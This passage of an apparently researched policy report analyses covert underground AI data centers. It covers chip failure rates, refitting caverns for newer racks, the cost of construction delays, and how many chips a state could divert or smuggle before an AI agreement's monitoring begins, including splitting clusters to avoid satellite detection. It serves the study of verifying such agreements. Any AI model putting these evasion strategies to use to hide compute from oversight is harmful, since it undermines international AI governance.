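The H100 rate is based on only two failed cards, so allowing for sampling error, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 3%. The data also cover less than five months, which is too short to show whether failures increase with age. Oak Ridge National Laboratory had 27,756 V100s and kept them more than 80% busy over five and a half years. In that time, only 0.4% of the chips had a memory error too serious for them to correct automatically. That figure covers just one type of fault, but it gives no sign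 of a large rise in failures in the fourth or fifth year.

The next table applies these rates to the 77,000 H100s in the 100 MW example.

| Yearly replacement rate | Spares per year | Spares over five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36% (A100s at Delta) | 280 | 1,400 |
| 0.82% (H100s at Delta) | 630 | 3,200 |
| 3% (upper limit for Delta's H100s) | 2,300 | 11,600 |
| 9% (if every accelerator or memory interruption at Meta meant a dead chip) | 7,000 | 35,000 |

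At the measured H100 rate, five years of spares would cost about $80 million at the 2025 price, or 3% of the $2.6 billion cost of the site's computers. Even at the upper limit, they would cost about $300 million. A state that could not buy replacements later could store them from the start, or let the site's computing capacity fall by about 1% a year. It would also need spare transceivers, switches, power supplies and pumps.

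Interruptions would cause more daily trouble than dead chips. If all 77,000 H100s worked on one job and failed as often as Meta's did, the job would stop about every 40 minutes. Engineers limit the lost work by regularly saving the model's progress, but the site would still need technicians around the clock.

Clean, dry air might reduce failures. Fewer than 1% of the servers in Microsoft's underwater Project Natick failed in two years, about an eighth of the rate on land. Microsoft credited the nitrogen inside the capsule and the absence of people to bump the equipment. Those servers had no GPUs, and a sealed capsule does not reduce faults in optical links. An underground hall could have dry air and technicians.

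### What matters to a state that sells no computing time

Rajgopal separates several kinds of value that people often confuse when arguing about depreciation. Exit value is what a buyer would pay for a chip today, while value in use is what the chip contributes to its owner's work. Replacement value is what the same computing power would cost to buy now.

A state with a hidden site would have little interest in exit value, because it could hardly sell or rent out the chips without revealing the site. Burry's argument would not matter to it either, since the state reports no profits. Market prices would affect it mainly as a buyer, because cheap used chips would lower the project's cost and the recent rise in rents increases it. Prices also measure what the state gives up by storing its chips while crews dig. At the recent contract rate, an H100 earns about $12,000 a year after running costs,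 so 77,000 of them would earn over $900 million a year.

The chips' value in use depends on how many still work and on what the state wants them to do. If the state wants to train or run a system of fixed capability, ageing reduces its existing computing power only through chip failures, which a modest stock of spares would cover. A new Nvidia release would not make that job harder. But if the job needs more memory or faster links than the old chips have, the state might finish it very slowly or not at all.

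Performance per watt matters because the hall's power supply is fixed. But the state benefits from more efficient chips only if it can still get them, and a strict agreement might prevent that.

If the state wants to keep up with its rivals, its share of world computing power matters most. At the current growth rate, a fixed stock of chips loses about 60% of its share every year, far more than it would lose through breakdowns. Better maintenance and spare parts would do almost nothing to slow that loss. To keep its share, the state would have to keep adding chips, or its rivals would have to stop adding theirs.

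## Whether a tunnel built for one generation of chips can house the next

A state with a working underground site could keep up with newer chips by installing them in the same halls. It would rarely have to excavate more rock, because each generation packs more computing power into less space. A hall built for H100s has plenty of room for their successors. Replacing the cooling equipment and the cables that serve the racks is harder. Crews would have to rebuild much of the interior of a site designed for air-cooled H100s, but one designed for Nvidia's Blackwell racks could take the next generation, Rubin, with far less work.

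### How the racks have changed

Power draw per rack has risen more than fivefold since the H100. Borecraft's *Why 600kW GPU racks force the 800VDC power transition* (2026) puts an H100 rack at roughly 40 kilowatts, close to the 41 used in the earlier calculations. Nvidia lists about 120 kilowatts for the GB200 rack, which holds 72 Blackwell chips. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's 800V Power Rack to Debut as an Optional Configuration* (2026) gives about 150 for the GB300 and 225 for Vera Rubin. Server makers plan for similar Vera Rubin loads. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* includes cooling for 227 kilowatts per rack, and GIGABYTE's *AI DLC POD NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows up to 240.

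In the table, AC is alternating current, which the grid supplies, and DC is direct current, which chips use.

| Rack | Kilowatts | Cooling | Supply to the rack | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four H100 servers | 41 | Air | AC | – |
| GB200 | 120 | Liquid for the main chips, air for the rest | AC | 1.36 tonnes |
| GB300 | 150 | Liquid for the main chips, air for the rest | AC | – |
| Vera Rubin | 225 to 240 | Liquid only | AC, or 800-volt DC as an option | Nearly 2 tons |
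| Rubin Ultra (planned) | 300 to 660 | Liquid | Mainly 800-volt DC | – |
| Feynman (planned) | 600 to 1,000 | – | 800-volt DC | – |

The figures for planned racks are much less certain. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* reports that the Kyber rack Nvidia showed in March 2025, meant for Rubin Ultra chips, would draw up to 600 kilowatts. TrendForce now expects about 660 kilowatts. Wccftech's *Datacenters Are Outstripping the Power Grid* reports 450, followed by 600 to 1,000 for the Feynman generation. The Kyber rack Nvidia showed in 2026 seemed to hold half as many chips, and Lockwood, who has described both versions in detail, could not tell whether it had become a 300-kilowatt rack.

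The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia's Kyber rack to be delayed until 2028, though Nvidia responded that its roadmap "is intact", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026). An engineer choosing cables today for a site that opens in four years therefore has to allow for racks that draw anywhere from 300 kilowatts to a megawatt.

### What a finished cavern can absorb

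The move from air to liquid cooling is the biggest change, because fans can't push enough air through a dense rack. An air-cooled B300 server from Nvidia moves about 0.7 cubic meters of air a second to remove 14.5 kilowatts of heat. At that ratio, a 225-kilowatt rack would need 11 cubic meters a second, enough to replace all the air in a small apartment every 15 seconds.

AMD's *Data Center Design Guide* advises against relying on air cooling above about 45 to 50 kilowatts a rack. For halls that already have air cooling, it suggests fitting radiators to the backs of the racks, which can raise the limit to 80 kilowatts, and adding liquid-cooled plates to the chips, which can raise it to 100. Neither upgrade is enough for Vera Rubin, so crews would have to install a full liquid system.

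Once the liquid system is in place, the new racks are easier to cool than the old ones because they tolerate warm water. Coolant can enter a Rubin rack at 45°C and leaves at about 55°C (Nvidia, *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*), and in a cool climate outdoor radiators can cool it without refrigeration. Underground, each liter of outside water can carry away more heat. The earlier estimate of 2.4 cubic meters a second for the 100 MW example assumed that the water warmed by 10°C. Fjord water could enter a Rubin site at 8°C and leave at 38°C, a rise of 30°C, so the site would need only a third as much. Main pipes and pumps that served H100s should be more than big enough.

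Higher power also strains the wiring inside the rack. Current is power divided by voltage, and today's racks distribute power at about 54 volts, so a 225-kilowatt rack carries roughly 4,200 amps. To carry such currents, Nvidia's latest rack standard uses a liquid-cooled copper bar rated for 5,000 amps, and it supports racks of up to 250 kilowatts (Gibson, 2026, *Nvidia opens Vera Rubin architecture to help scale AI factories*). A 660-kilowatt rack would need over 12,000 amps at 54 volts but only about 825 at 800 volts, which is why the next racks use the higher voltage.

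A cavern with an ordinary AC supply can also house racks that run on 800-volt DC. Nvidia's *Why Scaling AI Compute Performance Requires a New Power Architecture* describes a separate cabinet that converts the existing AC supply to 800-volt DC for the racks beside it, without changes to the building's electrical system. TrendForce estimates that each cabinet could serve one or two Rubin Ultra racks. Storage, network switches and cooling equipment can stay on AC, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture from Concept to Production*.

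Weight is less of a problem in a cavern than in most buildings. A GB200 rack weighs 1.36 tonnes, according to TechRadar's *This is what Nvidia's exaflop supercomputer in a rack looks like*, and Particle News' *Nvidia details Vera Rubin AI rack with 10x performance per watt* puts a Vera Rubin rack at nearly two tons. AMD considers raised floors, which have a hollow space underneath for air and cables, increasingly impractical for racks above 6,500 pounds, or about 2.9 tonnes. Concrete poured directly on rock can carry much more. Upper floors would be weaker, such as those in the two-story buildings inside Green Mountain's halls.

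A designer can prepare for most of these changes cheaply with wide doors, thick concrete, large main pipes and empty cable routes. At the earlier prices, 10% more space in the compact 100 MW example would cost $8 million to $15 million, or less than half a percent of the project. The designer could also install 800-volt DC power from the start. Nvidia calculates that the same conductor carries 85% more power at 800 volts DC than at 415 volts AC, and that one such system could serve racks from 100 kilowatts to over a megawatt.

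Common standards make it easier to guess what future chips will need. In October 2026, AMD, Google, Meta and Nvidia released a draft specification for the power, cooling and layout of AI data centers, according to IT之家's *OCP峰会：英伟达开放Vera Rubin架构助力全球AI工厂* (2026). But a state cut off from American chips might have to buy racks from Huawei, and a hall built to this specification might not suit them.

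Extra electricity is much harder to arrange than extra space. TrendForce reports that by mid-2025 the average wait for a large power transformer had reached about two and a half years, and the wait for the highest voltages had reached four to five years. A refit that needed more power could therefore take almost as long as digging a new site.

### Refitting the 100 MW example

Suppose the site opens with H100s and the state later replaces them with Vera Rubin racks, while the power supply and heat removal stay at 100 megawatts. The number of racks is 100,000 kilowatts divided by each rack's power in kilowatts. The table also shows a site that starts with GB300s. The last column gives computing power on 4-bit numbers, a format that H100s don't support, in exaflops (billions of billions of operations a second).

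| Chips | Kilowatts per rack | Racks | Accelerators | 4-bit exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 41 | 2,450 | 77,000 | – |
| GB300 | 150 | 667 | 48,000 | 730 |
| Vera Rubin | 225 | 444 | 32,000 | 1,600 |

Replacing the H100s would leave more than four-fifths of the rack positions empty. The site might hold even fewer new racks, because this calculation doesn't include power for network switches or storage. Supermicro's complete design runs 16 racks on 5 megawatts, which would give the whole site 320 racks and about 23,000 accelerators.

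Moving from GB300s to Vera Rubin would multiply the site's 4-bit computing power by about 2.2. This estimate uses 1.1 exaflops per GB300 rack, from Introl's *Why the NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 (Blackwell Ultra) Matters*, and the 3.6 exaflops per Vera Rubin rack that Tom's Hardware reported from Nvidia's 2025 roadmap. *Nvidia details AI rack strategy with Vera Rubin NVL72* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Nvidia advertises about ten times as many tokens per megawatt for Vera Rubin as for Blackwell. Nvidia's figure is for running models, which also depends on memory and the links between chips.

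The 40% yearly gain in performance per watt from the previous section is a better guide for the refit from H100s. The two chips' first large sales were about three and three-quarter years apart, so the gain compounds to a factor of about 3.5, which would take the site from 77,000 H100-equivalents to roughly 270,000. The gain could be smaller for training that relies on 16-bit numbers.

The next table shows what crews could keep in each case.

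| Part of the site | From H100s to Vera Rubin | From GB300s to Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers and main switchgear | Keep | Keep |
| Main water pipes and outside heat exchangers | Keep | Keep |
| Coolant pumps and pipes to the racks | Install new | Keep most, with larger connections |
| Air cooling and refrigeration | Remove most | Remove some |
| Power bars along the rows | Replace, or spread the racks out | Replace some, or spread the racks out |
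| Floor | Keep concrete, reinforce or remove a raised floor | Keep |
| Network switches and cables | Replace | Replace most |

Coolant equipment is the largest new item in the refit from H100s. GIGABYTE's units pump coolant to the racks and transfer its heat to the building's water. Each unit handles 1.8 megawatts, so the site would need at least 56. They could stand in the space left by the old racks.

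A row of 20 H100 racks draws about 820 kilowatts, enough for three Vera Rubin racks. If engineers put only three in each old row, they could keep the power bars and change just the connections. But the racks would then be far apart, and the fastest links between them need short cables. Teague and colleagues put the limit at about 3 meters for copper cables and roughly 50 meters for the optical cables to the nearest switches. A full row of 20 Vera Rubin racks would keep them close together but draw 4.5 megawatts, more than twice what Nvidia's planned DC supply can deliver to a row.

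A state could avoid most of this work by choosing air-cooled chips while they remain on sale. Air-cooled B200 servers draw about 14.3 kilowatts each, according to IntuitionLabs' *NVIDIA HGX Platform* (2025), so three could replace the four H100 servers in each old rack and use about the same power. By the first section's estimates, the site would then have 126,000 H100-equivalents, 64% more than with H100s and 17% less than with liquid-cooled GB200s. An air-cooled hall can take one more generation without much rebuilding, but Rubin's racks would require liquid cooling.

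### How long the computers would be off

No refit of this size is well documented, so these estimates rely on similar work. Fitting out an empty hall takes about 12 months in the earlier schedule. A refit from air to liquid cooling might take as long, since crews would have to remove old equipment but could keep the main power and water systems. A refit from GB300s to Vera Rubin should be much quicker because the new chips use the same type of rack, according to Tom's Hardware. If crews could swap five racks a day, 444 racks would take about three months, but that pace is an assumption, and network problems could easily slow the work.

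The site loses computing time during the refit and makes it up afterward:

months to catch up after reopening = months offline ÷ (speed-up − 1)

After 12 months offline and a 3.5-fold speed-up, the site would need about five months to match the total computation the old chips would have done without the refit, or two and a half months after three months offline and a 2.2-fold speed-up. Both refits would prove worthwhile well before another full generation of chips arrived, provided that the state did not urgently need the site in the meantime.

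Crews could also refit one hall at a time. If the site had ten equal halls and each took two months, the work would last 20 months, but nine-tenths of the computers would stay on. The total loss would equal two months of the old site's full output. However, a single large training job would have to run on a mixture of old and new chips, and the slower ones could hold it back.

### Tunnels compared with sealed underwater pods

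The chips in an underwater pod are much harder to replace. Technicians can't open a pod during its three to five years on the seabed, so a failed server stays off until a ship brings the whole pod up. Teague and colleagues report that Subsea Cloud, an American company, claims it can retrieve a pod in 4 to 16 hours, though nobody has confirmed this. Its pods draw about 1 megawatt each, so a 100-megawatt site would need around 100. At the claimed speed, one ship working continuously would take 17 to 67 days to lift them all. Workers would then have to open, refit, seal and return every pod.

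A pod is also hard to adapt to new hardware, because its shell, cooling system and cable to shore all have to suit what is inside. The 12 racks in the second version of Microsoft's Project Natick drew 240 kilowatts in total, about as much as one Vera Rubin rack. In a tunnel, crews can change the pumps without altering the rock and put new racks wherever there is space.

Technicians can also walk into a tunnel between refits to make the small repairs that large training jobs often need. This access is one reason Teague and colleagues think a state that wanted to evade an agreement would be more likely to build underground, or in a disguised building on the surface, than underwater.

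### Getting the new chips in

The entrance is unlikely to be too small for new racks. A standard open rack from Vertiv is 2.3 meters high, 0.6 meters wide and at most 1.2 meters deep, so it should fit through any entrance with a road and a large door. The 3-meter-wide preassembled units that Lefdal expects might not fit through a hardened site's blast doors, which may be much narrower than the tunnel behind them. Crews could bring in smaller parts and assemble them inside, but this would lengthen the shutdown.

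Every refit also requires buying a new set of computers. TrendForce's *NVIDIA's AI Rack Transition Accelerates* forecasts that Vera Rubin systems will cost roughly twice as much as GB300s. The 100 MW example would need only two-thirds as many racks, so the new set would cost about a third more than the old one. At the earlier estimate of $2.6 billion for a set of computers, even one refit would cost several times as much as digging and finishing the halls.

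For a covert site, obtaining new chips secretly may be harder than paying for them. The state would have to acquire about 32,000 new accelerators without the other parties noticing, then do so again for the next generation. An agreement that sent every new chip to a monitored facility would prevent refits altogether, however well the builders had prepared the hall.

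## How construction delay and chip ageing combine

If a state can buy its chips when an underground site opens, a long build delays it but does not leave it with old chips. A site that takes five years to build would open with about ten times the computing power it could have had at the start, on the same electricity. Its share of the world's computing power would still fall by almost 90%, because others would have built so many data centers in the meantime. If the state had to buy its chips at the start and store them, its share would fall by 99%.

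### Buying at opening or at the start

The calculation needs three numbers:

- T, the number of years until the site opens
- g, the yearly gain in computing power per megawatt
- G, the yearly growth of the world's AI computing power

The site's power supply stays the same, so its computing power depends only on the age of its chips. If the state buys them on opening day:

computing power = g<sup>T</sup> × what the site would have had at the start

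share of world computing power = (g ÷ G)<sup>T</sup> × the starting share

If the state buys the chips at the start and stores them, the site's computing power is the same as it would have been on the first day, but its share is 1 ÷ G<sup>T</sup> of the starting share.

The main case uses g = 1.6 a year, from Scher and Thiergart, and G = 2.5 a year, from Epoch AI. After two years, new chips do 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56 times as much computing per megawatt, while the world has 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25 times as much computing power. The late buyer therefore has 2.56 ÷ 6.25, or 41%, of its starting share of the world's computing power, and the state that stored its chips has 1 ÷ 6.25, or 16%. The table applies the formulas to the 100 MW example, which starts with 77,000 H100s, and includes the fast and slow construction times given earlier.

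| Time until opening | H100-equivalents, bought at opening | Share left, bought at opening | Share left, bought at start and stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 months (fast digging) | 169,000 | 48% | 22% |
| 2 years | 197,000 | 41% | 16% |
| 41 months (slow digging) | 384,000 | 22% | 4% |
| 5 years | 807,000 | 11% | 1% |

The site would start with about 0.5% of the world's AI computing power. After five years, its share would be about 0.055% if the chips were bought late and 0.005% if they were stored.

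A gain of 1.4x a year fits the server ratings better than 1.6x. At that rate, the late buyer would have 31% of its starting share after two years and 6% after five. The figures for stored chips would not change, because they don't depend on the yearly gain.

A state could also buy the chips partway through the build. In the main case, each year the chips spend in storage cuts the site's share by a further 38%, so the handicap is moderate if the state buys one year early and severe if it buys four years early. The 38% is an average, and the real loss would depend on when new chip generations arrived.

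### Why a late buyer still falls behind

The late buyer falls behind because its rivals have added power and it has not. Chip age can't explain the loss, since the buyer has the same chips as everyone else on opening day. If the world's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year and computing power per megawatt grows 1.6-fold, the power used by AI chips must grow about 1.56-fold a year (2.5 ÷ 1.6).

Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that the world's AI chips would draw over 10 gigawatts, not counting servers and cooling. The accelerators in the 100-megawatt example draw about 54 megawatts, or 0.5% of that. After five years of growth at this rate, the world's chips would draw about 93 gigawatts. The site's chips would still draw 54 megawatts, or about 0.06% of that, however modern they were.

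The largest sites have added power even faster. Epoch AI found that the power needs of the leading AI supercomputers doubled each year, while their performance grew 2.5-fold annually. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record power capacity for a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024.

A state could make up for a delay by building a bigger site. It would need about 244 megawatts after two years, or 930 after five, to open with the share that 100 megawatts would give it today. But a bigger site needs more excavation, electricity and chips, all of which could delay the opening further.

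### If the world's computing power grows more slowly

Growth of 2.5-fold a year may not last five years. According to Epoch AI, an AI data center typically draws about twice the rated power of its chips, so 93 gigawatts of chips would need nearly 190 gigawatts in all. That is about 47 times Greater London's average electricity use, based on the figure from Phillips-Robins and colleagues.

Larger projects also take longer. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that each tenfold increase in a company's computing power adds about a year between planning and use. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year and building an ordinary AI data center takes one to two years, but building a new chip factory takes four to five. If spending had kept growing at its pace at the time, OpenAI would have had a trillion dollars' worth of computing equipment around 2030. Adjusting for the longer lead times,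 Epoch AI estimated 2035, which implies that spending would grow about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. Computing power would grow a little over twofold a year, because each dollar buys more of it every year.

The next table uses a range of growth rates, with g fixed at 1.6. The top row uses Epoch AI's average since 2022, which includes the 2023 surge. In the bottom row, the world replaces its chips but adds no power.

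| Yearly growth of world computing power | 2 years, bought at opening | 2 years, stored | 5 years, bought at opening | 5 years, stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3-fold | 24% | 9% | 3% | 0.3% |
| 2.5-fold | 41% | 16% | 11% | 1% |
| 2-fold | 64% | 25% | 33% | 3% |
| 1.6-fold | 100% | 39% | 100% | 10% |

Slower growth helps the late buyer far more than it helps a state with stored chips. In the bottom row, the late buyer loses no share, while stored chips still lose 90% of their share in five years.

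All these figures assume that the total computing power in use grows as fast as chip sales. Epoch AI's rate of 2.5 is the yearly growth in the computing power of chips sold each quarter, whereas a site's share depends on all the chips installed. If sales grow steadily for long enough, the total grows at the same rate, because recent sales make up most of it. At 2.5-fold growth, chips sold in the last two years provide 84% of the computing power ever sold. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the latest yearly growth of total capacity at 2.6-fold, which fits the assumption. However, Epoch AI counts chips when they are delivered, so its total includes some that are not yet running.

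The assumption fails if sales change abruptly. If the computing power sold each quarter stayed at its current level from now on and owners retired nothing, the world's total would still grow about 2.6-fold in two years and fivefold in five. Stored chips' share of that total would fall to about 38% of its starting level after two years and 20% after five. A late buyer would have about the same share after two years as if it had bought at the start, and twice as much after five, because the chips on sale would keep improving at the same rate while the world's total grew more slowly.

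### How long a fixed job would take

A state that wants to train one particular system may care less about its share of world computing power than about the date it finishes. If the job would take N years on the chips available at the start, then:

finishing date with stored chips = T + N

finishing date with chips bought at opening = T + N ÷ g<sup>T</sup>

Astronomers have used the second formula to ask whether to wait for a faster computer. *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, 1999), a half-joking paper, assumes that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, which is about 1.6-fold a year, as in the main case here. At that rate, any calculation that would take less than 26 months on today's machines finishes earliest if it starts immediately. Longer calculations finish earlier if they start after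 some delay. One that would take 41 months should start a year late, on a better computer, and would finish about three months sooner. *Simulations* (2012) describes the same choice as a race between two research groups and also warns that Moore's law will eventually fail.

The training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations described earlier would take a little over six months on H100s in the 100 MW example. That is far below 26 months, so a state that already had the chips and an ordinary building to run them in would finish soonest by starting at once. If it waited 41 months for a tunnel, it would finish after about 47 months with stored chips or 42 with new ones, so most of the schedule would be spent waiting either way. Waiting for the tunnel would get the job done sooner only if the job took more than four years on the original chips.

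Better algorithms would shorten the job on both old and new chips. Computing would then take up an even smaller share of the schedule, so the age of the chips would matter less.

Delay matters less to a state that wants as much computing as possible over many years. A typical American surface site opens after 24 months, and the underground site in the slow case opens 17 months later. If each state buys its chips when its site opens, the underground site starts with nearly twice the computing power, because its chips are newer. Within 18 months of opening, the underground site would match the surface site's total output to date, if the surface site kept its original chips. At the lower gain of 1.4 times a year, this would take about 28 months.

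### What a delay costs a company

The $550 million that Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate as the cost of a year's delay is 5.5% of the life-cycle value of a 100-megawatt American data center. That value, roughly $10 billion, is what all the expected future profits are worth today. They give three causes for the loss:

- **Delayed revenue.** A site full of Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month when it starts running at full capacity. A year's delay pushes all its income further into the future, where it is worth less today.
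- **Idle capital.** Money committed to the project earns nothing while the owner waits. If the owner has borrowed it, the interest builds up and the lenders may want to renegotiate.
- **Compounding effects.** A company that gets computing power sooner can develop better models sooner, which bring in customers and help its researchers build the next models.

Discounting accounts for almost all of the estimated loss. The Carnegie model discounts future money at about 6% a year after inflation, so delaying every payment by a year cuts its value today by 5.7%, almost exactly the estimated loss. The $550 million therefore seems to include little or nothing for the compounding effects.

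It doesn't include aged chips either. Phillips-Robins and colleagues assume that the owner replaces the chips every four years and that each new set will be about as profitable as the last. They tested this by comparing trends in computing power per watt and in price, and found that the two roughly cancel out, though a small error in either trend would change the result. In their model, a late site earns its profits later, with newer chips.

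Chips could age before use if companies sign long-term contracts with fixed delivery dates and a delay in getting power leaves the chips in warehouses. On a four-year replacement cycle, chips bought at the start of a 41-month build would be due for replacement seven months after the site opened.

Their figures for delays of 12 and 18 months are $543 million and $877 million, so a 17-month delay would cost about $820 million. That is more than three times the low estimate for hardening the site and about two-thirds of the high one, so a company could easily lose more from the tunneling delay than it spends on the tunnel.

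### Why a state would count the loss differently

A state with a secret site sells no computing time, so opening late doesn't delay any revenue. What matters to the state is whether the site gives it a military or research advantage in time. A company that opens a year late loses 5.5% of its project's value, but a state could lose nearly all of the value or none, depending on whether the advantage still comes in time.

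*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will begin a "hundred-year dynasty". A government that believed this would see little value in coming second, even with a working data center. An OpenAI paper on AI and international security describes thresholds at which a new capability overturns military deterrence, and gives the example of AI that speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. A state that got such a system 17 months after its rival would by then be almost 13 years of ordinary progress behind.

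If a rival has a 20% chance each year of winning the contest, a 17-month delay cuts the site's expected value by 27%, compared with about 8% at the Carnegie discount rate. The 20% is only an illustration, but a state that expected a close race would choose a high number, and for that state a slow tunnel would be a poor investment even if it held the latest chips.

Governments trying to win an AI race also have better uses for the extra construction time. Berg and Ho estimate that an American national project could bring the growth of AI computing forward by two years. The extra 17 months needed to build underground would cancel most of that gain.

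The contest may also last longer than planners expect. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that if growth in computing power slows, AI agents could take years longer than current trends suggest to manage software tasks that take people a month. The forecast does not account for AI speeding up its own development without more chips, which would shorten the contest. A state that wants a hidden site as insurance, in case others break an agreement or a war destroys its surface data centers, may lose little by opening it a year or two late.

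### Opening one hall at a time

A state can start using the finished halls while it builds the rest, as surface developers routinely do. Colossus 1, xAI's data center in Tennessee, grew from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 200,000 in February 2025, according to Epoch AI.

Suppose the 100 MW example has ten equal halls. In the slow case, the access tunnel takes 13 months and each hall then takes 1.6 months to dig. If fitting out and testing a hall takes 12 months, and crews can do this work while others dig, the first hall opens after about 27 months. Another hall opens every 1.6 months until the site is complete at 41 months. The table shows when the site would finish the training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations, assuming the work spreads perfectly over all available chips.

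| How the halls open | When the state buys its chips | First computing | Training run finished | H100-equivalents when complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | At the start | Month 41 | Month 47 | 77,000 |
| All at once | At opening | Month 41 | Month 42 | 384,000 |
| One at a time | At the start | Month 27 | Month 40 | 77,000 |
| One at a time | As each hall opens | Month 27 | Month 34 | 294,000 |

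Opening in phases saves seven or eight months on this run. Even with stored chips, the phased site finishes before a site that waits for every hall to be ready and installs new chips. By month 41, the phased buyer's oldest chips are 14 months old, so it has 23% less computing power than a buyer that purchases everything that month, but it could replace the older chips later.

Phasing also narrows the gap with surface sites. Phillips-Robins and colleagues expect the typical American site to start running after 24 months and reach full power after 36. The phased underground site would start three months later and be complete five months later. Without phasing, it would start 17 months after the surface site.

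These results are optimistic because they assume that blasting never interrupts the installers, that the access tunnel can carry debris out and servers in at the same time, and that enough power is available for the first halls. Large training jobs also run poorly on a mixture of chips, and few operators would move a job onto new machines every seven weeks. A more realistic plan might open the site in two or three stages and save less time. Epoch AI points out that developers may build one part of a large site first to reduce the risk in later parts, which prevents them from working on everything at once. An underground builder has good reason to do this, since the first hall would show what the rock is like.

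### Lost time or aged chips

A hidden site would open with outdated chips only if the state had to buy them early. The objection that the site would open too late applies regardless of when the state buys the chips. It is strongest for a state in a close race and weakest for one that wants a particular system eventually or a reserve for emergencies.

If the state has to buy its chips at the start, lost time and chip ageing are about equally serious. In the main case, rivals' extra power cuts the site's share by 36% a year, and ageing cuts what is left by another 38%. At the lower gain of 1.4 a year, the figures are 44% and 29%, so lost time reduces the share more than ageing does. The argument about outdated chips therefore depends on something that forces an early purchase, such as an agreement that puts every new chip under monitoring.

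## How an agreement on AI changes the value of a hidden site

An agreement that monitored chip production would set a deadline for buying chips in secret. A cheating state would have to buy before then, so many tunnels would open with chips that had already spent months or years in storage. These chips would keep nearly all their value relative to everyone else's computing if the agreement stopped legal computing from growing, but would lose about 60% of that value every year if legal computing kept growing at today's pace.

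### The last day to buy chips

The head start is the time between the beginning of secret preparations and the day an agreement takes effect. If a site takes longer to build than the head start allows, the state has to buy the chips before the agreement and keep them somewhere until the site opens:

months in storage after the agreement = build time − head start

The table uses the build times from earlier sections. A zero means the site opens before the agreement takes effect, so the state can fill it with new chips.

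| Head start | Retrofit (12 months) | New site, fast digging (20 months) | New site, slow digging (41 months) | Slow digging plus a ground survey (53 months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 20 | 41 | 53 |
| 12 months | 0 | 8 | 29 | 41 |
| 24 months | 0 | 0 | 17 | 29 |
| 36 months | 0 | 0 | 5 | 17 |
| 48 months | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

If a new tunnel took as long to build as real caverns have, a state would have to start at least three and a half years before the agreement to open it with current chips. Few governments could predict the date that far ahead, though one taking part in the negotiations could prolong them.

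A state could also start digging as insurance and decide later whether to put computers in the tunnel. Digging before the agreement would break no rule, and it could cost as little as $90 million, compared with $2.6 billion for the computers. The state could therefore afford to start the tunnel long before it might be needed, and wait to buy the computers until an agreement looked likely.

A cheater's head start in buying chips would end when governments began controlling chip sales, which might happen before the agreement was fully in force. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that the devices for monitoring data centers would take one or two years to get ready. Controls on chip sales could start much sooner, because so few companies design and make AI chips.

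The state could use the chips elsewhere until the tunnel was ready. Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 accelerators, so it could divide the 77,000 H100s in the 100 MW example among 16 buildings. Each building would draw about 6.5 megawatts, and satellites don't reliably find data centers that small. But separate clusters are poorly suited to one large training run, and the state would later have to move all the chips underground without anyone noticing.

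### How many chips a state could divert

Smuggling into China gives some idea of how many chips a state could obtain in secret. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites reports from six news outlets that smugglers moved tens to hundreds of thousands of AI chips in 2024, despite American export controls. The 77,000 chips in the 100 MW example fall within that range.

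One smuggler reportedly handled a $120 million order for servers containing 2,400 H100s. The example site would need 32 orders of that size. At the same price of $50,000 per chip, these orders would cost about $3.9 billion, roughly 50% more than the earlier estimate for the site's computers.

Restricted Nvidia chips probably still reach China, through routes that include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia. Kondi (2026), in *Covert Compute*, traced these routes using Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company records. That an outside researcher could do this suggests that large purchases leave a paper trail, although a known route does not show where the chips are now.

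Chip smuggling is an imperfect guide to what would happen before an AI agreement. Smugglers have to get chips past American export controls, but a government preparing to cheat could also divert chips that its own companies had bought legally. Most buyers of smuggled chips, however, want to use them in business and have less need to hide them for a decade.

The most detailed estimate of what a state could divert comes from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters. In its scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than humans in every way) and then delay it until 2040. The group presents this course, which it calls Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a forecast.

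The group estimates with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort to divert chips, starting one year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power. The group assumes that the United States carries out its side of the plan competently and never gets unambiguous evidence of cheating.

In online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, participants gave the median size of a hidden project as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that others discover it. According to one reply, AI Futures Project assumes a smaller Chinese project of about 500,000 H100-equivalents in one branch of the scenario, in a world with about 200 million at the start of 2029.

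The next table converts these amounts into megawatts, assuming that all the chips are Nvidia's Vera Rubin. A 100-megawatt site with these chips would have about 270,000 H100-equivalents. More efficient chips would need less power.

| Hidden computing power | H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | IT load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the 80% interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 74 MW |
| Chinese project in the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 185 MW |
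| Median cited in discussion | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 560 MW |
| High end of the 80% interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 1,040 MW |

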